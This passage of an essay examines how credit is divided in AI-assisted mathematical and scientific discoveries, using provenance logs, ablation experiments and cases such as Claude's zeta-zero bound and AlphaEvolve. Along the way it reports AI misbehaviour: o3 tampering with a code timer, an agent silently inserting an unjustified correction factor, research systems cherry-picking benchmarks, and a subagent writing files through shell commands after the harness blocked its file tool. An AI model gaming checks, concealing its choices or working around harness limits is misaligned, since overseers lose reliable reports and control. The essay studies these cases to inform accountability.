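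The evidence that Nguyen's contributions were irreplaceable is also thin. Nguyen ran no controlled test of what the agent would have done with a different kind of hint, and acknowledges that a different agent might have found the right version by searching the existing program. The development log does not record who proposed each fix, so those attributions rest on Nguyen's memory, checked against the agent's review of its own sessions. A separate session from the day before does support Nguyen's claim to the redesign. Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so there was little chance to observe cases where Nguyen was wrong and the agent was right. The count of three essential interventions also depends on how they are divided. The main text counts rejecting a bad patch and finding the correct formula separately, while the appendix puts them in one row.

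The Shapley value gives the rule some mathematical support. In Sempere's example of an employer with one job and three equally good applicants, the employer gets 75% of the value and each applicant gets about 8%. With only one applicant, the split would be even. If the employer is replaced by a physicist and the applicants by three interchangeable agents, the physicist's share rises simply because more agents are available. But the two agents that did no work get as much as the one that wrote the program. Scarcity is a reasonable basis for setting a wage but a poor one for recognizing what someone did. Mathematicians don't usually withdraw credit for a proof because a colleague could have found it too.

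### Should credit follow causes at all?

King holds that credit should follow causal intellectual contribution. A funder who pays for both the mathematician and the computing may be as indispensable as the earlier authors, and the Shapley value would then give the funder an equal share. King's view excludes the funder because paying for research is not an intellectual contribution to it. His conditions also set a threshold for giving an AI system substantive credit, so they avoid the problem of dividing it into shares.

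Requiring that the discovery would probably not have happened otherwise brings back the problem of overdetermination. If a rival's system would have found the same proof a month later, the first system fails the test, just as Newton does. One fix, based on Chockler and Halpern's method, is to ask whether the result would have depended on the system if the rival had been absent. With that change, King's view fits most ordinary judgments better than irreplaceability does.

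Other writers tie credit to something besides causal contribution. Authors are usually required to be able to take responsibility for their work. *The sounds of science* (2019) adds that a co-author must also be able to benefit from the credit, for instance through promotion or funding, which an AI system cannot do however much it contributed. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that, at least at first, whoever created an AI system will hold both the responsibility and the credit for its results. That would be simple to administer, but it would give no credit to an outside researcher who used the system and supplied the key idea.

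*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that records can reveal an AI system's involvement but cannot settle who understands, endorses and answers for the resulting judgments. It describes creative work in which people have ownership without credit, and peer review in which they have responsibility without ownership. Such cases are a good reason to require a person to take responsibility for a paper, but they don't show that this person made the discovery.

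If credit is mainly an incentive, the best division is the one that encourages the most good research, and it may not match anyone's causal share. Royalties for an author who died decades ago would encourage no new work by that author, but leaving out the author's name would still misdescribe how the discovery came about. Recognition therefore has to reflect causes at least enough to show who contributed and what they did. How much recognition each contribution earns also depends on its difficulty and originality, which neither the Shapley value nor the degree of responsibility measures.

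Shares are less useful to people who mainly want to know what AI systems can do. In the invented example, the AI's Shapley value is 0.5, but the AI would solve the problem only one time in five if it worked alone.

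## What can a record of the work show?

Weighing contributions requires knowing what each party did. People misremember long exchanges with a model, and a finished paper leaves out most of the exchange. A provenance log is a record of how a result came about, ideally made by software during the work.

### What a log contains

A full log of AI-assisted research contains every prompt and output, with the time of each. It also contains the tool calls, in which a model runs a program, opens a file or searches the web, and their results. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, recommends adding the model's exact version, the date of access, any standing instructions and the settings that control randomness. These details matter because a company can change a model without notice, and the same prompt may then give a different result. To be useful for credit, the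 log must also show what people did, including which attempts they rejected and when they told the model to stop or go on.

Mo argues that software has to capture all this automatically, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards what an agent did with 10,000 configurations overnight. The software should also record how the items are linked, such as which data an analysis used.

The general scheme for recording such links is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards. The consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines PROV's terms, and the documentation for prov, a Python library for writing these records, explains the three basic ones. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a dataset. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities, as running a program does. An agent bears "some form of responsibility" for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.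 People, organizations and software can all be agents in this sense, not just AI systems.

Suppose a mathematician asks a model to prove a lemma. In the record, the prompt is an entity, the model's run is an activity that used it, and the proof is a new entity that the run generated. The model is the agent for the run, and it acted for the mathematician, who is also an agent. If a colleague later shortens the proof, the record gains another activity, another agent and a second proof derived from the original, so anyone can trace the short proof back to the prompt.

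Earlier extensions of PROV covered the training of machine-learning models and people who steer a computation. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) adds AI agents that steer the work themselves and connects their actions to the rest of the record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, keeps PROV's relations for use, generation and derivation unchanged, but it also needs relations that PROV does not directly express, such as evidence supporting or contradicting a claim. Software can easily log that an agent opened a file before it wrote a proof. But credit is mostly about ideas, and even with a complete log, someone has to read both the file and the proof to judge whether the proof took an idea from the file.

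### The zeros of the zeta function

Anthropic's August 2026 result on the Riemann hypothesis has an unusually detailed public record. The work began when a staff member with no mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) names the staff member as Jarred Sumner and describes two sessions. In the first, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands and checked one another's work. The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself".

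Readers can follow the ideas in two longer documents. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* is Claude's history of the second session, compiled from the logs. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is an annotated transcript of a single subagent.

In the second session, one instance of Claude, the coordinator, talked with Sumner and wrote briefs for the subagents, which could not see the conversation or each other. The coordinator resisted encouragement at first. It read 106 ideas that had survived the first session, found no partial proof among them, and told Sumner that this was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". Sumner pressed it to try anyway, and within half an hour it opened thirteen lines of research, none of which led to a proof.

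About 21 hours in, when almost all the results had been negative, Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions". Nineteen minutes later the coordinator launched a subagent called E2. Its brief drew on a result that another subagent had returned twelve hours earlier and that the coordinator had not used since.

E2 worked with a matrix, a large table of numbers that it could compute from the primes without knowing where the zeros were. A matrix like this has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, which can be positive or negative. A zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue, and a pair of zeros off the line for at most one positive and one negative. The coordinator planned to count the negative eigenvalues and so limit the number of pairs off the line. E2 found no negative eigenvalues in any range it could compute, so the plan gave no information, and E2 counted the positive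 ones instead.

In a long stretch containing N zeros, let D be the number of distinct zeros on the line and p the number of pairs off it. Using the primes, one can show that, up to a negligible error, at least 3N/4 eigenvalues are positive, so D + p ≥ 3N/4. Each pair contains two zeros, so D + 2p ≤ N. Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives D ≥ N/2. At least half of the zeros are therefore on the line, which already beat the record.

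While the subagents were writing this up, Sumner asked the coordinator to guess what he would request next. It guessed two thirds, and three minutes later he wrote "Push it to 2/3". A subagent called E2-pairs then found a sharper inequality that gave two thirds, although its brief had steered it towards a different method. Better test functions raised the figure to 67.2%.

| Contribution | Who made it |
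|---|---|
| Choosing the Riemann hypothesis as the problem | Sumner |
| Proposing to count negative eigenvalues | The coordinator, building on a subagent's result |
| Counting positive eigenvalues, which gave one half | E2 |
| Deciding to aim for two thirds | Sumner, after the coordinator guessed the target |
| Finding the inequality that gave two thirds | E2-pairs |
| Checking the proof and relating it to earlier work | Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, mathematicians at Anthropic |
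| Organizing the Lean version | Eric Easley of Anthropic, working with Claude |

Sumner's request for more directions contained no mathematics, but it may well have been necessary. The coordinator had left the key result alone for half a day, and its opening reply suggests that it might have given up much earlier. We can't tell from the log what would have happened without the request, because it records only one course of events. The request was also easy to supply. According to a footnote in Anthropic's post, a prompt with similar encouragement helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, and a simple program could send "keep going" at regular intervals. Sumner therefore has a weak claim to the mathematics. But anyone judging Claude's autonomy has to count his messages, because a person kept deciding to go on.

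The history also shows that Sumner offered more than encouragement. Three of the thirteen opening lines of research came from his mathematical suggestions. Two failed, and one reproduced known results. None led to the proof, and without a log nobody outside the session could have known that.

Even the count of helpful subagents depends on how someone sorts them. According to the post's footnotes, 13 subagents contributed ideas to the two that developed the argument. The history lists six that were useful to the paper without being part of the proof, and seven that produced other things. The total of 13 seems to combine these two groups, which makes the discovery look more collaborative than it does in the log.

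### The same record, different descriptions

Alpöge and Furman independently rederived the argument in Claude's paper, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, read the paper. In September, *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (Lamzouri, 2026) gave a conceptually simpler proof and added two estimates not in Claude's paper. In November, *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) obtained the same bound by combining methods from two papers published around 2000.

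These writers could all consult the same public record, but they describe the discovery differently. Ye writes that Alpöge and Furman raised the bound "using Claude". *Optimising Selberg's method for critical zeros* (2026) says that Claude discovered the proof "autonomously". Lamzouri falls in between, crediting Claude with producing the proof and the two mathematicians with verifying it.

The original paper's account also changed between versions. An early version, *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros on the critical line*, lists Claude as its author and describes Sumner as "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author". The version of 11 August, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026), says only that Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. The version of 21 August has the same title but lists Alpöge and Furman (2026) as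 the authors, with a note that Claude discovered and wrote the argument.

The disagreement seems to be about whether encouragement counts as co-authorship and whether checking a proof makes it partly one's own, not about who typed what. Readers cannot settle those questions from a log, but they can rule out some answers. For example, Ye's phrase suggests that Alpöge and Furman directed the search, but according to Anthropic's record, they became involved after Claude had found the proof.

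### A supervision log from physics

A log made for one purpose can be poor evidence for another. Nguyen, the physicist in *Physics Is All You Need?*, published a supervision log with the finished software and recommends that all AI-assisted scientific software come with one, like a laboratory notebook. The log began as a shared memory, because the agent kept no memory between sessions and needed a file listing what had failed and what had worked.

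The log served that purpose well. After the agent solved a problem with grid spacing on the third day, no later session investigated it again. The log also helps to date events. For example, the agent added an unjustified correction factor of 0.27 to the program and removed it 50 minutes later, after Nguyen objected.

But the log didn't record whose idea each fix was, because the next session's work didn't depend on it, so Nguyen had to rely partly on memory. A second pass then rebuilt the classification of the 15 problems from the log without seeing the original. The two classifications matched on the kind of problem in all 15 cases, but on how much the physicist had helped in only 12. Only two of the 15 entries have a high confidence rating. The full transcripts would probably have settled the rest, but they were no longer on the disk when the audit took place.

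### What logs leave out

People get ideas outside the system that keeps the log. For instance, the session that supports Nguyen's claim to the redesign was in a different coding tool. If Nguyen had worked out the redesign over lunch with a colleague, there might be no trace of it. A log of Sumner's session would not show where a non-mathematician had found three specialized suggestions. These gaps matter a lot in the Navier–Stokes dispute, where the parties disagree about what one side had learned about the other's unpublished work.

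The log doesn't record a model's training either. E2 never used the network. It recalled from memory the theorem by Baluyot and three colleagues that the whole result depends on, and other subagents later found the published paper and confirmed that the theorem matched. The coordinator's decision to count negative eigenvalues is harder to trace. It drew on a theory that no subagent had looked up, but the coordinator had also read one-line notes from the first session that described a related idea. According to Anthropic's history, whether those notes prompted the decision "cannot be told from the logs".

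Crediting earlier mathematicians therefore takes people who know the literature. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard praised Anthropic's post for giving due credit to previous work. But the original post did not mention Aryan, whose work the argument also uses. The version Anthropic posted three days later names him.

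A record of the work shows decisions built into the harness only through their effects. E2 once tried to save a report with its file-writing tool, but the harness blocked this because subagents had to return their findings as text. E2 wrote its notes through shell commands instead. In the physics project, the agent solved problems alone by comparing its output with that of an established program, but Nguyen had arranged this testing before anyone wrote any code. Nguyen regards this supervision protocol as the physicist's main contribution, and someone who counted only the messages in the sessions would miss most of it.

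The most serious gap is the reasoning that a model does not write for others to read. The published transcript of E2 has 35 thinking blocks, all blank because the exported file omitted their text. After 32 minutes without output, E2 wrote its opening theorem and then wrote that the coordinator's plan was empty. After another 37 minutes with almost no output, it wrote the whole argument for one half all at once. So the record shows which subagent had the central idea and roughly when, but not how the subagent reached it.

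The one clue is an unexplained column that E2 added to a program more than an hour before it wrote out the argument. The column gave the number of eigenvalues that must be positive, calculated using only numbers that can be computed from the primes. This calculation is half of the eventual proof. The record shows that E2 had this half early, but not whether it already saw how to use it.

Published logs are also selective. Claude wrote short summaries to replace most of E2's tool calls in the transcript, and Anthropic removed some details of its computer systems. A log of one successful run doesn't show failed runs that nobody reported.

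### Can a model's own account fill the gaps?

Mo warns that when a model is asked how it reached a result, its answer may not reflect the process that produced it. People cannot fully explain their own thinking either, but Mo points out that a colleague who keeps giving unreliable explanations loses credibility, whereas a model has no reputation to protect.

In the zeta record, Claude's summaries can be checked against the logs. The coordinator twice credited the wrong subagent. It named referee D as the source of a repair to the proof, but referee A had proposed the repair, referee B had noticed the same gap, and D had made the repair rigorous. It also credited another referee with some bookkeeping that E2-pairs had written a quarter of an hour before that referee read it. The early version of the paper, from 11 August, repeats the error about D. It also says that Claude found the argument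 in a single session, while the later version says two.

These mistakes did not take credit from any person, since all the subagents were instances of Claude. They look like the mistakes of someone who knows the result well but is unsure of the order of events, which is often what matters in a dispute over credit. Claude also wrote the account that the corrections come from, but they deserve more trust than the original summaries because they follow the logs, and the transcript gives message numbers that a skeptical reader can look up.

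Other evidence suggests that models may answer a direct question truthfully without volunteering the same information. The agent in the physics project did not mention that its factor of 0.27 had no basis in theory. When Nguyen asked where the number came from, the agent confirmed that it was neither in the theory nor in the program the agent was copying. Mo describes a similar case from June 2025, in which the evaluator METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make some code run faster. Instead, the model tampered with the software that timed the code. When METR asked whether this was what the user had wanted, the model answered no ten times out of ten. But both questions were about facts that someone could check, so truthful answers to them are little evidence that a model can say where an idea came from.

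A paper that an AI system writes about its own research can mislead in the same way. Mo cites a 2025 study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of two open-source systems that carry out research and write it up. Among other faults, the systems chose favorable benchmarks and selected results after seeing them. These problems were easy to miss in the finished papers, and finding them required the logs and code. A model's account can therefore help readers navigate a long log, but it is a poor replacement for the log itself.

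### Should logs be compulsory?

Mo wants research tools to keep logs by default and notes that no major journal requires authors to submit them. King likewise lists "complete provenance" among the requirements for developing AI scientists. The case for logs is stronger for credit than for correctness. Readers can check a proof without knowing where it came from, especially if it has a Lean version, but without a log, they have to trust a researcher or company with a stake in the answer when told that a model worked alone.

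Mo concedes that compulsory logging would have drawbacks. Storage and computing cost money, and the extra paperwork would fall hardest on small research groups. Logs can expose sensitive data, such as patients' records. Researchers may also avoid speculative ideas if they expect strangers to read their false starts. Mo suggests introducing requirements in stages, subsidizing the infrastructure for universities and exempting exploratory work. The exemption would make credit harder to assign, because many discoveries begin as exploratory work, including Claude's bound on the zeros.

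Volume is a harder problem. The transcript of E2 covers three and a half hours and fills 68 pages, even with most of its tool calls cut to summaries. At that length, transcripts of the 58 subagents that ran would fill nearly 4,000 pages. The 31 million tokens from both sessions come to roughly 20 million words, which would take a person more than a thousand hours to read. Mo proposes automatic checks for everything, human inspection of random samples, and full review only for high-stakes claims. Models could do more of the reading, as Claude did for Anthropic's history, but then someone has to check the models' reading.

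Settling a question of credit usually requires only a small part of the log. In the zeta case, a reader could reconstruct most of the table above from Sumner's messages, the coordinator's briefs and the first appearance of each key idea. A rule that researchers must keep their logs but need not publish them would also make privacy easier to protect. An editor or prize committee could then ask for the relevant pages in a dispute. Such a rule would have preserved the physics project's transcripts with little effort. It would work less well when a company holds the only copy and is a party to the dispute, unless someone independent can confirm that the log is complete and unaltered.

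## What can be learned by repeating the work with one contributor removed?

An ablation, an experiment that repeats the work with one component removed, could show how likely Claude was to find its bound without Sumner's messages, which a log can't show. It is also the most direct way to estimate the probabilities used in methods like the Shapley value.

### Designing an ablation

Researchers set the task and a test of success, such as whether Lean accepts the proof. Then they choose one thing to remove, such as an expert's hint, generic encouragement, part of the harness, access to the literature, or the stronger of two models. They run the system many times with it and many times without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the success rates. One run of each kind is not enough because a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the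 next time.

Each run should also start from the same point. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen made a general request for the agent to reconsider the design, then later explained the physics to it in the same project. Nguyen never tried just pointing the agent to the other branch of the reference program, which it had already read. Nguyen could have tested each of these three messages on a separate copy of the agent.

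Suppose a model solves a problem in 8 of 20 runs with a hint and in 3 of 20 without it. The success rates are 40% and 15%, a difference of 25 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance, is √(0.40 × 0.60/20 + 0.15 × 0.85/20), or about 13.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly −2 to 52 points, so the hint might do nothing or might raise the success rate by 50 points. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would take about 140 runs with the hint and 140 without it.

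### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Rare successes make this worse. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs, an evaluator scores them, and the best ones go back into the prompt. The team tried it on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a grid with three positions in each of n directions without any three lying on a line. People wrote the scoring function and a skeleton program that added points in order of priority. The model wrote only the function that set the priorities.

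In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. At that rate, the complete system would have a 56% chance of failing twenty times in a row, so a researcher who removed one component and saw twenty failures would learn very little about what that component contributed.

People also stepped in partway through FunSearch's work on a related problem, the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow. FunSearch first raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read its program, noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric sets, which raised the bound to 2.2202. About four fifths of the gain therefore came after people spotted the symmetry. But this compares results before and after they stepped in, which is different from repeating the work without them, and the symmetry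 they spotted was in FunSearch's own program.

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) described a successor that can rewrite whole files of code. In their overview diagram, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". The user supplies the evaluator and a starting program. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made mathematical discoveries and advised on how to formulate them.

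Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two tasks, with three runs for each setting. On both, they tried not feeding earlier programs back into the prompt, and leaving out background information about the problem. On one, a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, they also tried using only a small model, letting the system rewrite only one function, and turning off the prompts the model wrote for itself. Every removal made the results worse. These tests show that the parts of the harness mattered, but they show little about what the people contributed, because every run kept the human choice of problem and evaluator.

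Nobody can remove the evaluator completely, because without it AlphaEvolve couldn't choose between programs. Customers of Google's AlphaEvolve cloud service still have to provide an evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The work this takes seems to vary widely. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, while Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, report that preparation usually took no more than a few hours per problem. An ablation that starts from the finished evaluator gives the system the benefit of that work, however long it took.

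Researchers can, however, compare two human formulations of the same problem. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did this for an inequality in Fourier analysis where a smaller bound is better. AlphaEvolve had improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They rewrote the problem so that the search covered more functions, and all three methods they tested reached 0.3482 on a budget of $20 each. The new formulation improved the bound by nearly twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had. This is only one problem, but it suggests that the formulation can matter much more than the search.

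### Removing a hint

Georgiev and colleagues tested a hint that contained no method. They asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The plane has q² points, and the aim is to leave out as many as possible. Without the hint, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of q log q points. They then ran it again and told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and it eventually matched the target. When q is 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million and q log q is about 94,000.

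This resembles Sumner's request to push the zeta bound to two thirds, which also gave a target but no method. But Georgiev and colleagues knew from the literature that their target was reachable, which nobody knows about an open problem. They also describe only one experiment of each kind and don't give a success rate.

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, compared several kinds of guidance on the same 40 tasks. In each task, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra had to convince a checking program of a claim through several rounds of questions. In one task, the program secretly scrambled one of two networks, and the agent had to identify which network had been scrambled to show that the two differed.

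| Guidance | Content | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the task | 9 |
| Engineer | Practical tips, such as saving time for the final answer | 14 |
| Student | A general direction for that type of problem | 9 |
| Expert | How the makers built this particular puzzle, and a strategy for it | 22 |

The expert's gain is very unlikely to be luck, since three runs without guidance passed 9.3 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. But the expert knew how the puzzle's makers had built it, and no mathematician has that kind of information about an open problem. The experiment therefore probably overstates what an expert could add to a real discovery.

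With the student's hint, the number of tasks where the agent's basic method was inadequate fell from 24 to 18, while the number where it had roughly the right approach and still failed rose from 7 to 13. The hint gave the agent better ideas that it couldn't carry out. An ablation that recorded only passes and failures would have shown no benefit from the hint.

Gideoni and colleagues varied the hints given to ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. With the developers' prompt, which suggested where to put large circles and which software to use, the system reached the best known packing in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one run out of three. If the hints had no effect and four of the six runs succeeded by chance, those four would include all three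 hinted runs one time in five. The developers' prompt also gave the best known result as a target and the minimal prompt didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the advice.

The same advice made two simpler search methods slightly worse, with one result falling from 2.632 to 2.626 and the other from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the developers had written the prompt to correct mistakes typical of ShinkaEvolve. *MathAdv* (2026) reports a similar split for proofs in Lean, where hints in ordinary language can help general-purpose models but interfere with models trained specially for proofs. A researcher therefore cannot measure a hint's value on one system and assume it applies to another.

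There is less evidence about encouragement, which made up most of Sumner's messages. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Gómez-Serrano says that phrases like "You can do this" seemed to help AlphaEvolve, and adds, "We don't know why." This is an impression from months of use rather than a measured effect, but it would be easy to test because only one sentence has to be removed.

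Sometimes a log shows which contribution to remove. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), people gave an agent a list of five example research directions, and its later hypotheses included versions of all five. This overlap makes the list a strong candidate for removal, although people had also set the research question and design constraints, and had asked for bolder hypotheses when they added the list. Repeating the runs with the list removed would show how often the agent reaches the same directions without being given them.

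### Removing the tools, the harness or the literature

Taking away tools can have a larger effect than taking away advice. Shu and colleagues gave two models, Terra and the stronger Sol, 18 tasks, such as finding the largest flow through a network. With tools for running code, Terra passed 10 and Sol passed 12. Without the tools, each passed 2. Sol's advantage disappeared, so part of what looked like the model's contribution depended on the software around it.

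Results for the harness are more mixed. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. One method asks a model for many programs and keeps the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other also gives the model a few earlier programs that ran successfully, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. The harness helped more in *CodeEvolve* (2025). On the 26-circle problem, its simple baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system, and with 32 circles only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. CodeEvolve's ablations used a fairly small model, while the simple methods in the other comparison used Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A harness may add less when the model is strong, which would fit both results.

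Even within one system, the most important component can change with the task. *AutoScientists* (2026) removed four components of a multi-agent system on four tasks. On one biomedical task, performance fell most when the agents could no longer give each other feedback, with the correlation between predictions and measurements dropping from 0.87 to 0.71. On another, it fell most when the agents had to work independently.

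Researchers can't remove the model, but they can swap it for another. Georgiev and colleagues ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with an expensive one on a fairly easy inequality. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but it cost so much less that it was more cost-effective. However, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions on Nikodym sets. Results from the inequality alone would have suggested that the expensive model only saved time.

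*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tests how much a system gains from searching for relevant papers before it proposes new code. On a circle-packing task, the score rose from 0.389 to 2.735 without the searches and to 2.981 with them, so the system made about 90% of the improvement without searching. On a task of predicting molecular properties, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without the searches and to 0.815 with them, so the system made only a quarter of the improvement without searching.

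Open-ended research is harder to test because the agents choose their own questions and success has no single score. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that agents in a shared research environment recovered known findings and made new ones, but it does not determine how much each part of the environment contributed. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) compares human-led research with research by agents and acknowledges that the comparison was not controlled. The agents started with a dataset, code, evaluation methods and baselines that people had already built.

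### Deleting the answer from the model

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes removing a known result from a trained model, then testing whether the model can derive it again from only basic axioms and tools. The removal would use unlearning, a way of altering a trained model to remove specific information, which developers usually want for privacy, copyright or safety. The proof checker Lean or a set of hidden tests would check the answer. One suggested target is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a long text without going back over letters it has already read.

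Yang proposes deleting a theorem's whole "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, supporting lemmas and chains of reasoning, because the model could use these to reconstruct the theorem if only its statement were deleted. The paper reports no experiment.

Verifying the deletion would be difficult. Yang suggests questioning the model indirectly, looking for traces of the knowledge in its internal activity, and testing whether a little retraining brings it back. These checks can reveal leftover knowledge, but passing them all doesn't prove that none remains. Yang cites research showing that some deletion methods stop a model from producing the content without removing the knowledge, which a little retraining can restore.

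Defining the forget-closure is an even bigger problem. Every proof of a theorem from axioms is a chain of reasoning that leads to it, so deleting all such chains would delete the proof the model is supposed to find. Someone has to decide how much to delete. If they delete too little, the model may just join two lemmas it remembers, and if they delete too much, it may fail because it lacks things every mathematician learns as a student.

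In unlearning research, a model that rebuilds a deleted fact from other facts counts as a failure, but it could be the success Yang is looking for. To tell a failed deletion from that success, researchers would have to know how the model reached its answer, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. The result is also ambiguous if the model can't rebuild the fact, because the deletion may have damaged its mathematics in general. Yang would check for damage on unrelated subjects, but damage seems most likely in the mathematics closest to the deleted result.

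If a model could reproduce a result after it had been thoroughly deleted from the training data, that would be good evidence that the model can do more than recall. It would not settle who deserves credit for a new discovery, because a new result was never in the training data and only the earlier work it drew on could be deleted.

### Why researchers rarely repeat famous discoveries

Once a discovery is public, later models may have trained on it, and any agent with web access can look it up. Researchers can avoid both problems by using an older model without web access. Gideoni and colleagues, for instance, point out that the training data of their Gemini models ended months before AlphaEvolve's results appeared. Human knowledge of the discovery is harder to exclude, because whoever writes the prompt for a repeat run knows which approach worked and may hint at it without meaning to.

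Often only the company that owns the system could repeat the work. For example, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, and two colleagues used a Google system called FullProof that is not publicly available. A company also has little reason to pay for an experiment that might make its model look less impressive, or to keep an old model running for others to test.

Cost rules out many repeats even when the system is available. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem in their main comparison because of the expense, even though each run cost $20. At a million dollars a run, the forty runs in the invented example would cost $40 million and still not show whether the hint had any effect.

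Restarting from a saved point would take much less computation than repeating everything. If Anthropic kept the full state of Claude's session, it could make many copies from just before Sumner asked for more directions and send his message to half of them. The original coordinator launched the crucial subagent nineteen minutes after that message, so each copy might need to run for only about an hour. This would test one message rather than the whole collaboration, but that message matters most in the record.

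A person cannot return to an earlier state of knowledge and repeat the work. Vakil and his colleagues asked the AI for a proof of a simple case, and its proof gave them the idea for a more general one. Vakil first told Quanta Magazine that he would have found the proof given enough time, and then that he wasn't sure. He can't find out by trying again, because he already knows the proof. Other mathematicians could try in his place, but they would differ from him and from each other, and few specialists work on any one problem.

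Famous discoveries come from the attempts that succeeded. Tao describes AI's successes in mathematics as scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures". A system that succeeded once after many failures will probably fail on its next attempt, even with nothing removed. The fair comparison for a run with one contributor removed is therefore with new runs of the complete system, not with the original success.

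### What a clear result leaves open

Even a large, well-measured effect doesn't show that a contributor deserves credit. The tools in the experiment by Shu and colleagues raised the pass rate by 44 points for one model and 56 for the other, while the expert's advice raised it by about 33 on a different set of tasks. Nobody would conclude that a program for running code deserves more credit than the expert. Conversely, a contributor may deserve credit even if removing it changes nothing, because another contributor could have supplied the same idea. This is another case of overdetermination.

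Ablations also measure averages, while disputes over credit are usually about one event. Suppose thousands of runs confirm the rates in the invented example, 40% with the hint and 15% without it, and the hint never causes a failure. Then 15 of every 40 successes with the hint would have happened anyway, but nobody can tell which ones. A researcher who gave the hint and got a proof could say the hint was probably needed, with odds of 25 to 15, but couldn't be certain. The average is enough for someone who wants to know how often the model succeeds without the hint, which is 15% of the time.

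## How can a new discovery be told from a rediscovery?

Logs and ablations can help show who produced a result, but not whether someone else produced it earlier. If someone did, they have priority, and neither the AI system nor its user has made a discovery. The result may still be good evidence of what the system can do, depending on how the system reached it.

### Four kinds of result

When an AI system gives a correct answer to a research question, it may have done any of four things:

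- It retrieved an answer that somebody had already published.
- It worked out a known answer for itself.
- It applied a known method to a question that was still open.
- It introduced a new idea.

Retrieving a known answer and working it out again are both rediscoveries, so credit for the result goes to whoever had it first. Working it out again does take some ability in the subject, though, while a good search engine can retrieve an answer. Whoever applies a known method to an open question gets priority for the answer, but the method's inventor deserves part of the credit. A new idea usually earns the most credit because other people can use it elsewhere.

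Each distinction needs a different kind of evidence. Telling whether a system retrieved an answer or derived it requires knowing what happened inside the system. Whether the answer was already known depends on the literature, including parts nobody has read for decades. Specialists have to judge whether a method amounts to a new idea, and they may disagree. Lean can't settle any of these questions, because it checks only that a proof is valid.

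### Ten "unsolved" problems

Paul Erdős scattered his problems across more than a thousand papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom started a website that collects them and marks each one as open or solved. "Open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a published solution.

In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced results that GPT-5 had found on ten Erdős problems "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that he hadn't known about. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode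 embarrassing, that Weil's post disappeared, and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized.

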